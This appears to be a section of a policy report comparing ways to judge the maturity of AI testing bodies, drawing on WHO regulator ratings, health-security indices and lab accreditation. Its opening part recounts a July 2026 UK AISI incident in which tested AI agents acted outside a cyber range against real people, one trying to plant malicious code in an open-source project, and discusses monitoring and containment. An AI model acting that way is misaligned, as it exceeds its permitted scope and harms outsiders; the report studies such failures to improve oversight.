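### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

UK AISI failed in a different way in July 2026. It had the model, the staff and a difficult test, but it lacked adequate control over what the model could do during the test.

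AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges that the institute was comparing. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

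The test stayed isolated from the institute's other systems, but it had internet access by design. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time and no longer is. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had also published a toolkit for isolating such tests a year earlier, so it would have received full marks for containment on a scorecard based on open tooling. A better indicator would have been the date the institute last reviewed its decision to allow internet access, compared with the release dates of the models tested since.

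The institute did well at stopping the incident and less well at noticing it.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First known action outside the test (25 July) to the alert (28 July) | About three days |
| Alert to the end of all the runs | Within an hour |
| Alert to the public report (4 August) | Seven days |
| Alert to clearance for most testing to resume (about 1 October) | About nine weeks |
| Alert to the second investigation (23 October) | 87 days |

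The three days matter more than the hour, because an agent can do harm throughout that time, though an organisation describing its own response will naturally stress the hour. Nobody was watching the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring, which picked up unusual data leaving one system. The institute found all ten runs only when it reviewed the transcripts afterwards. If the agent that set off the alarm had behaved a little differently, the other runs might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

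The institute has since introduced live monitoring, tightened internet controls and changed how it designs such tests. According to AISI, it paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and resumed most testing around 1 October. The institute lost capacity for about two months because it could not run its most demanding hacking tests as usual, although its staff, budget and compute had not changed. Better containment in July would have avoided most of that loss.

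The institute was unusually open in its reporting. It published a 35-page technical report that lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law, a legal news service, including its own decisions, such as not telling the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the model to treat the task as having no legitimate solution when one existed. The institute planned an outside review by METR and began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. In October, UK AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why the model had acted as it did, alongside a separate one by Anthropic. By then, the institute held that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

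This openness is some evidence of maturity. To write such a report, a body needs logs good enough to reconstruct events and leaders willing to put their own mistakes on record. The institute did not blame the model, although the model's bad behavior would have made that easy. Other testing bodies can use the report to check their own systems for the same weakness.

But the institute was not entirely free to choose whether to disclose the incident. The agents had left traces on a public website, a maintainer had seen the malicious code, and the institute had to ask GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what was left. The story might well have come out anyway. A dramatic incident can also bring a testing body welcome attention as well as embarrassment. Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools were.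 There is no evidence for that, and a test that ends with a government apologising to strangers would be a strange way to seek publicity.

Disclosing an error that outsiders could hardly have found, such as the faulty router in Zero Energy, is stronger evidence. But the router also counts against the institute. In August it promised extra checks that its tasks were set up correctly, and in December it had to report that another range was set up incorrectly. Zero Energy took five months to build, so the fault may predate the promise, but the new checks did not catch it before the tests ran.

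Maturity depends more on what an institute does after reporting a failure than on the report itself. An institute that frankly reports the same kind of failure every year is honest, but it has not become more dependable. For UK AISI, the results of its check of past evaluations would settle much of this question, together with the time it takes in the next incident for an alert to follow an agent's first forbidden action. If that time falls from three days to a few minutes, the new monitoring works.

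### Australia's new institute

Australia shows that a country can have an institute, funding and international partners before it tests anything. It was a founding member of the international network in November 2024, a year before its government announced an AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with the new institute to share research and work together on best practice in evaluation. None of these steps required a working test. The institute is still new, so this doesn't make it a case of mimicry. Britain took 13 months to get from its taskforce to its first published results, and at the same speed an institute announced in November 2025 would publish in December 2026. Until the institute publishes results, its funding and agreements are evidence of what the government intends.

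### The bias in case reports

The public learns of a failure only if someone notices it and someone has a reason to reveal it. Suppose one testing body has ten failures in a year, notices eight and publishes six. Another has twenty and notices five, one of which reaches the press. The first body fails half as often, but a reader who counts public failures would rate it six times worse.

The British and American cases became public in ways that each reveal some kinds of failure more readily than others. Journalists find disputes that involve several organisations, because someone usually has a grievance. IFP described the Mythos response because it supported an argument about budgets. UK AISI reported its own incident after it had affected people outside government. A quiet failure inside a body that publishes little, in a country where few reporters cover the subject, would probably not become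 public in any of these ways. The lack of similar stories about the Japanese or Chinese bodies is therefore very weak evidence that they perform better.

None of these cases involves the most serious kind of failure, in which a test misses a dangerous ability and leads officials to believe that a model is safe. Such an error may leave no trace for months, and if someone later misuses the model, investigators may not connect the harm to the test. Access disputes and directors' departures are much easier to see, so they are overrepresented here whether or not they matter most.

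Case reports also rarely include how often things went right. The July incident is an exception, because the institute published the number of runs. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or about 3%. The other five models had no known cases in a combined 44 runs. Other laboratories can use these figures to judge whether their own experience is unusual. There is no such total for the access disputes, so nobody can tell whether 2024 was a bad year for UK AISI or an ordinary one that happened to get press coverage.

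If funders and legislators judge testing bodies by their known failures, those bodies have a reason to hide failures. A reporting rule agreed in advance would weaken that incentive. Each body in the international network could report every action outside a test, every refused request for access and every serious fault in a published result, along with the number of tests it had run. Outside auditors would have to check a sample of the logs, since a body that reported no failures might not have looked for any.

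## Readiness scorecards and what maturity ratings in other fields predicted

Scorecards avoid part of the bias in case reports, because assessors ask the same questions about every country whether or not anything has gone wrong there. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in Beijing in November, uses this approach to rate how prepared 24 countries are to govern the risks of frontier AI. That is much broader than testing, but one indicator comes close to what a testing body does.

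### How the World Internet Conference rated 24 countries

The assessors divided readiness into six dimensions: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, risk monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The dimensions contain 22 secondary indicators, which are based on 130 facts. For each country, researchers looked for public evidence of each fact and answered yes or no. Laws and institutions counted only if they existed on 31 August 2026. Actions, such as investigations and emergency exercises, counted only if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

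The answers determine a country's tier on each secondary indicator, from S (the best) down to D. A country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets, and assessors don't add up the answers. The World Internet Conference doesn't give countries an overall score or rank. It describes countries in tier S or A on an indicator as having "relatively stable arrangements".

Indicator 2.3 covers red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the evaluation of whole systems. It uses four facts:

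- Red-team results: domestic institutions have published them for specific models or systems.
- Pre-release review: the country has arrangements for assessing safety before deployment.
- System results: domestic institutions have published evaluations of whole systems or AI agents.
- Guidance: officials have issued guidance on red teaming or evaluation methods.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
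| S | Red-team results, pre-release review and system results |
| A | Red-team results and system results; or pre-release review, system results and guidance |
| B | Red-team results; or pre-release review with either system results or guidance |
| C | Any one of pre-release review, system results and guidance |
| D | None of the four |

Under these rules, a country with the two kinds of published results and nothing else gets an A, while one with red-team results, pre-release review and guidance gets a B. This makes sense, because a ministry can write guidance without running a test.

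Fewer than 40% of the countries, so at most nine of the 24, reached the top two tiers on this indicator. About two-thirds did so on setting and updating standards. The top tiers aren't equally demanding on the two indicators. A country can get an A on standards by adopting international ones word for word, joining the relevant international committee and publishing a work plan. The gap is still consistent with the common suspicion that governments find rules easier to produce than tests. Only about a fifth of countries reached the top two tiers on controlling how companies deploy AI.

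### What the scorecard can miss

The design's best feature is that adopting a rule doesn't count as carrying it out. To get an S on incident reporting, for example, a country needs both a legal duty to report and an official record of a specific incident. This gives some protection against isomorphic mimicry, the copying of outward forms. Oddly, the design also means that a country can't get an S on emergency response unless it has had an AI incident to respond to.

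A bigger problem is that researchers answered "No" whenever they found nothing in the listed sources. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that an arrangement may exist even if nobody could find evidence of it, but the tiers don't reflect that uncertainty. A country that tests in secret therefore gets the same answer as one that doesn't test. This matters for the United States, where the testing centre had published reports on only about one in eight of its first 40 evaluations and the White House has kept its testing framework from the public.

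Allowing "unknown" as a third answer would show how much a country's rating depends on secrecy. For example, a country might have system results and official guidance, while nobody outside government knows whether it does red teaming or pre-release review. Its tier on indicator 2.3 would be C if it does neither, and S if it does both and the red-team results are public. Reporting "C to S" would be more accurate than reporting a single letter.

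Indicator 2.3 also counts companies' work, because its sources for red-team results include developers' own model and system cards. A country that is home to a large AI company could therefore reach tier A without a government testing body. The UK and the US both meet the published conditions for at least an A, since their testing bodies have published both kinds of results. The indicator therefore can't show how those bodies differ in staff, money or leadership.

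None of the 130 facts covers technical staff or computing power. The closest ones are whether a country has a dedicated budget for AI governance, funding for safety research, a national safety institute, and AI training for civil servants. These are also yes-or-no questions, so Britain's £66 million and America's $10 million would count equally as dedicated funding. None of the facts covers how many models a body tested or whether it finished testing them before their release. The scorecard may still be a reasonable guide to how broad a country's AI rules are, but using it to judge testing ability would repeat the mistake of judging a body by its legal powers.

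One of the three co-leads, Zeng Yi, is from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as are some members of the writing group. The other two co-leads are from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge. China is one of the 24 countries, and the Beijing institute has published a safety benchmark, the kind of work that earns credit under another indicator. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that any rating is wrong. Readers can check the ratings against the published conditions, and because the countries aren't ranked, there is less to gain from distorting the ratings.

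### One analyst's ratings of UK AISI

In April 2026, Rost rated UK AISI and five other ways of governing AI on six qualities drawn from political theory. The possible ratings were strong, adequate, strained and failing.

| Quality | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Ministers created the institute without legislation and changed its remit twice in 15 months |
| Accountability | Adequate | It publishes reports and faces a parliamentary committee, but nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses access |
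| Corrigibility (outside power to correct or stop a system) | Failing | It can't compel disclosure, demand changes or block a release |
| Non-domination (people's ability to contest decisions that affect them) | Strained | Developers can withdraw at will, and the institute no longer covers bias and discrimination |
| Subsidiarity (authority at the right level) | Adequate | It shares tools and works with other countries, through a fragile network |
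| Resilience | Strained | It has no basis in law, and nothing would replace it except its public software |

These ratings are weak evidence of whether the institute's tests are any good. The institute got its worst rating because it lacks legal powers. Voluntary commitments by AI companies are rated higher on the same quality, as "strained", because the companies can at least correct their own models. This difference is reasonable if the question is who can stop a dangerous system, but it would mislead anyone using it to compare testers.

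Rost acknowledges being the only rater and having designed the framework, and publishes the criteria so that others can disagree. The criteria for "failing" on resilience include single points of failure and a lack of redundancy, so that rating seems at least as apt as "strained" for a body that nothing would replace. Some of the evidence also went out of date quickly. The paper describes the United States as having withdrawn from joint testing commitments, but three months later the British and American bodies published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The American centre isn't among the six cases, so the ratings can't show which of the two bodies is more mature.

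### Medicines regulators

Neither of these AI ratings is old enough for anyone to compare it with what happened afterwards. The World Health Organization (WHO) has been rating public bodies for much longer. It began with vaccine regulators in 1997 and later combined several assessments into its Global Benchmarking Tool, as Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020), in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, explain. The tool places medicines regulators at one of four maturity levels:

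1. Some elements of a regulatory system exist.
2. The system is developing and performs some of its essential functions.
3. The system is stable, works well and fits together.
4. The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving.

The version they describe has 268 sub-indicators, spread over functions such as approving medicines, inspecting factories and overseeing clinical trials. Under the WHO (2023) manual, a sub-indicator scores 0 if a regulator has no evidence for it and 0.25 if work is under way. Full implementation scores 0.75 while it is recent and 1 once the regulator has shown it consistently over time. The difference between those two scores is a simple way to separate capacity from maturity. On this scale, a testing body that introduced live monitoring last month would get 0.75 for it, however good the monitoring was.

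Each sub-indicator belongs to a level. To reach level 3, a regulator must fully implement everything in levels 1 and 2 and 90% of level 3, with a plan to finish the rest within a year. Level 4 requires everything in the first three levels and 80% of the fourth. The country's overall level is that of its weakest function, so strong laboratories can't make up for poor factory inspections, as they could if the scores were averaged.

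A regulator first rates itself and uploads its evidence, which WHO checks. A team of WHO staff and experts from regulators that aren't under assessment then carries out the formal assessment. The country may ask for an outside expert to be replaced if it can justify the request. Assessors mostly judge employees' skills from the regulator's work or by watching a factory inspection, rather than by testing employees directly.

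In December 2018 Tanzania became the first African country with a confirmed level 3 rating. Assessors had visited earlier that year and required changes before granting it. Formal assessments are slow, and only 26 countries had gone through one by the end of 2019. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues put 50 of WHO's 194 member states at level 3 or above, but many of the ratings for countries outside those 26 were estimates based on older assessments.

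WHO has since added a second step. Under a policy that WHO (2021) issued and later revised, a regulator at level 3 can apply to become a "WHO-listed authority", whose decisions other countries may rely on. It must first pass a separate evaluation of the quality and consistency of its work. Evidently WHO doesn't consider a maturity level sufficient proof of performance, even after outsiders have inspected the regulator. The first listing lasts five years, but serious concerns trigger a new review sooner. A listing can be limited to some products or functions, much as Singapore's level 4 rating in March 2026 was for medical devices (WHO, 2026).

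All this makes the tool a careful assessment, but it can still fail to predict anything. Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues, who mostly work for WHO, don't report whether better-rated regulators are better at keeping dangerous medicines off the market. The best-known test of ratings against events is the pandemic.

### Health security scores and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their preparedness for epidemics and other health emergencies. It ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. The Joint External Evaluation is an older, voluntary review in which outside experts and national officials score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to such emergencies. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months of the index's publication and tested both sets of scores.

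*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares both scores with how long each country took to detect its first case, counted from 31 December 2019 for cases linked to travel from China. It also compares them with deaths per million people up to 11 March and 1 July 2020. If the scores predicted performance, better-rated countries should have detected the virus sooner and had lower death rates.

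The study found no useful relationship between the scores and detection time. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because both correlations are positive, better-rated countries tended, if anything, to report more deaths. But the relationships were weak. The scores accounted for only about 10% and 14% of the variation in deaths, which are the squares of the correlations.

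The two scores were closely correlated, at 0.82. Agreement between scorecards shows that their authors looked for similar things, but both scorecards can still miss what matters. The same would be true if several AI scorecards all ranked the same country first.

Another early paper, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similar conclusion for the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. A later review, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, reports that the index failed most published checks.

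But the result depended on the period researchers studied. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed the major EU countries and the UK for longer.

| Period | Correlation between index score and deaths per person |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 (better-rated countries had more deaths) |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 (better-rated countries had fewer deaths) |

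By July 2021, better-rated countries also had a lower share of deaths among known cases, with a correlation of −0.74. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the index was misleading, useless or fairly good, depending on the cut-off date.

Defenders of the scores argue that reporting and politics distorted the early comparisons. Suppose one country has 1,000 COVID-19 deaths per million and records 95% of them, while a less prepared country has 1,500 and records half. The official figures are 950 and 750, so the better-prepared country looks worse because it records more of its deaths. Well-rated countries also tend to have older populations and busier airports, which raise the death toll but have little to do with preparedness.

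This can explain part of the early failure, and Goldschmidt's later figures are what we would expect if it does. But they aren't strong confirmation, because the countries are few and fairly similar, and vaccines had changed who died by July 2021. The index may have been measuring the ability to buy and distribute vaccines quickly, which is useful but only part of what it was meant to measure. *Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index*, from 2024, still reports weak relationships in some studies and the expected ones in others.

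The argument from politics is that a country may have good laboratories and a detailed plan, but its leaders may ignore both. In that case the score was right about capacity, and the poor outcome came from a decision the index didn't try to predict. This is a fair defence of the index as a list of things to fix, but not as a guide to which countries would cope, because coping depended partly on political decisions.

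Ratings of AI testing bodies have the same weakness. When UK AISI lost early access in September 2026, its own abilities did not change. A scorecard of those abilities would therefore have stayed the same, wrongly implying that the institute would test new models.

The reporting problem is probably worse for AI. Deaths are countable in principle, and demographers can estimate the ones that officials missed. The number of AI incidents that nobody noticed is much harder to estimate.

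### Laboratory accreditation

A water company that wants to know how much lead is in its pipes usually looks for a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, rather than asking how many chemists the laboratory employs. An independent accreditation body sends technical experts to check the laboratory's methods, equipment, records and impartiality, and to watch staff at work. The laboratory has to show that its staff are competent, its methods suit the purpose, and it knows how uncertain its results are. Accreditation covers a stated list of tests, so a laboratory may be accredited to test for lead in water but not for bacteria in milk.

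The standard also requires laboratories to check their results against those of others where they can. In a typical exercise, an organiser sends the same sample to all of them and scores each result with a simple formula:

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers reasonable. A z-score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 means the laboratory must find out what went wrong. If a sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre, σ is 0.5 and a laboratory reports 11.6, its z-score is 3.2.

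AI testing bodies could do this with an open-weight model, which is an unusually good sample because every laboratory can have an identical copy that doesn't spoil. Suppose several bodies run the model on the same hacking tasks, the accepted score is 50% and σ is four percentage points. A body that gets 36% has a z-score of −3.5. Since every body tested the same model, the likely causes of the low score are poor elicitation, a faulty set-up or a different scoring method. The international network's joint testing exercises are a step towards this, although they have aimed to improve methods and haven't graded the participants.

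The accepted value is harder to establish. A chemist can add a known amount of lead to clean water, but nobody knows the full extent of what a model can do. An average of the laboratories' scores would hide any fault in the software they share. Models with planted abilities would solve much of this problem, because whoever planted an ability knows it is there.

Accreditation depends on test methods staying useful for years. Accreditation bodies commonly work in cycles of up to five years, with visits in between, and WHO's first listing also lasts five years. That is a reasonable period for a method that measures lead in water. But if the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double nearly 13 times in five years. If an accreditor had spent six months approving UK AISI's Zero Energy range, the test would no longer have distinguished between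 the newest models by the time it was approved.

So accreditation would have to cover how a body works, while individual tests are added and dropped. Assessors could check whether the body validates each new test, records model versions and settings, measures how much elicitation improves performance, and has people read the transcripts. Accreditation already has a version of this, called a flexible scope, which lets a competent laboratory add or change methods within agreed limits without waiting for a new assessment visit.

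Finding assessors would be difficult too. WHO can draw on regulators from almost 200 countries, but very few governments have tested an unreleased frontier model. For now, the British and American bodies would largely have to inspect each other, perhaps with help from independent evaluators such as METR. Some of those evaluators depend on the same developers for access. Classified work would narrow the choice of assessors further.

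The workload would also need to be much lighter than WHO's. If gathering documents for each of 268 sub-indicators took half a day, the total would be 134 staff-days, more than the 120 that a full model evaluation takes in the earlier illustration. A body with two dozen employees would have to give up one such evaluation to complete the assessment.

### An illustrative maturity scale

The scale below is an illustration. No government or standards body uses it, and its thresholds are judgement calls. It borrows WHO's four levels and WHO's rule that the weakest function sets the overall level. An assessor could observe every condition.

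| Level | Access to models | Quality of tests | Containment | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Started | Tests only models that anyone can buy or download | Runs other bodies' tests unchanged | Has written rules for isolating models | Has a budget and a head |
| 2. Working | Has tested an unreleased model in the past year | Builds its own tests and checks transcripts | Isolates its tests and reviews logs afterwards | Has repeated a full evaluation on a new model |
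| 3. Repeatable | Got early access to three-quarters of leading developers' major releases in the past year | Gets results close to another laboratory's, and its hardest tests still separate the newest models | Watches runs live and reconsiders internet access for each new model | Kept testing through a change of director, with any vacancy under three months |
| 4. Dependable | Has kept level 3 for two years, with a legal right to access | Finds abilities that outsiders have hidden in models, in a blind trial every year | Outside auditors have found no unreported incident in two years | Kept level 3 through a change of government, with money settled for several years |

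A body must meet the lower conditions in a column before it can claim a higher one. The ratings below apply the scale to the public record as of early December 2026.

| Function | UK AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2. Early access is common, but the White House interrupted it in September | 2. NIST reports tests of unreleased models, without saying what share of releases they cover |
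| Tests | 2. Its own tests are among the most demanding in public use, but the newest models beat its hardest cyber range | 2. It has private tests and methods for catching cheating, but few results that outsiders can compare |
| Containment | 2, close to 3. It added live monitoring after the July incident | 2. It isolates tests and has software for reviewing transcripts |
| Continuity | 3. It worked through changes of government and director | 2. It has kept publishing, but has had no permanent director since July |
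| Overall | 2 | 2 |

Under the weakest-function rule, both bodies are rated level 2, although the British one is plainly ahead in money, staff and continuity. The rule suits someone who needs to know whether a test will happen in time, because any one failure can prevent it. It is less useful for comparing two bodies, so assessors should publish the whole table and treat the overall number as a warning. UK AISI's containment rating also follows WHO's practice of withholding full credit for recent improvements. That rating should rise if live monitoring works for another year and the institute reconsiders internet access each time a new model arrives.

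The access ratings are the least certain. If leading developers made 12 major releases in a year, UK AISI would need early access to at least nine to reach level 3, but no public list shows how many it missed. An inspector who could read the institute's access records might well give it a 3. Someone outside the institute would have to decide which releases count as major, because a body that wrote its own list could raise its rating by leaving out the releases it missed.

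Secrecy matters more for the American centre, whose tests may be better than its public work suggests, particularly if staff use them in classified settings. A rating based on public documents should therefore be "2 or higher" for tests and containment. The centre's continuity rating is more certain because it is public knowledge how long the director's post has been vacant.

Six months would be a more sensible term for a rating like this than five years, with an earlier review if a leading developer withdraws access, an AI agent acts outside a test, the director leaves without a successor, or the newest model beats the hardest test. Under those rules, assessors would have reopened UK AISI's rating three times since July 2026, after the July incident, the September interruption and the Zero Energy results. They would have reviewed the American centre's rating when its directors left in April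 and July.

Someone would have to check whether the scale predicted anything. Health researchers argued over which outcome to use after the deaths had happened. Assessors of AI testing bodies could choose one in advance, such as how often, within 90 days of release, outsiders find a serious weakness that the body had tested for and missed. The small number of bodies would still be a problem. With ten, the size of the international network, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so even one as strong as Goldschmidt's −0.55 wouldn't be convincing. It would be more practical to follow each body over time and see whether it misses fewer serious weaknesses after its rating goes up.
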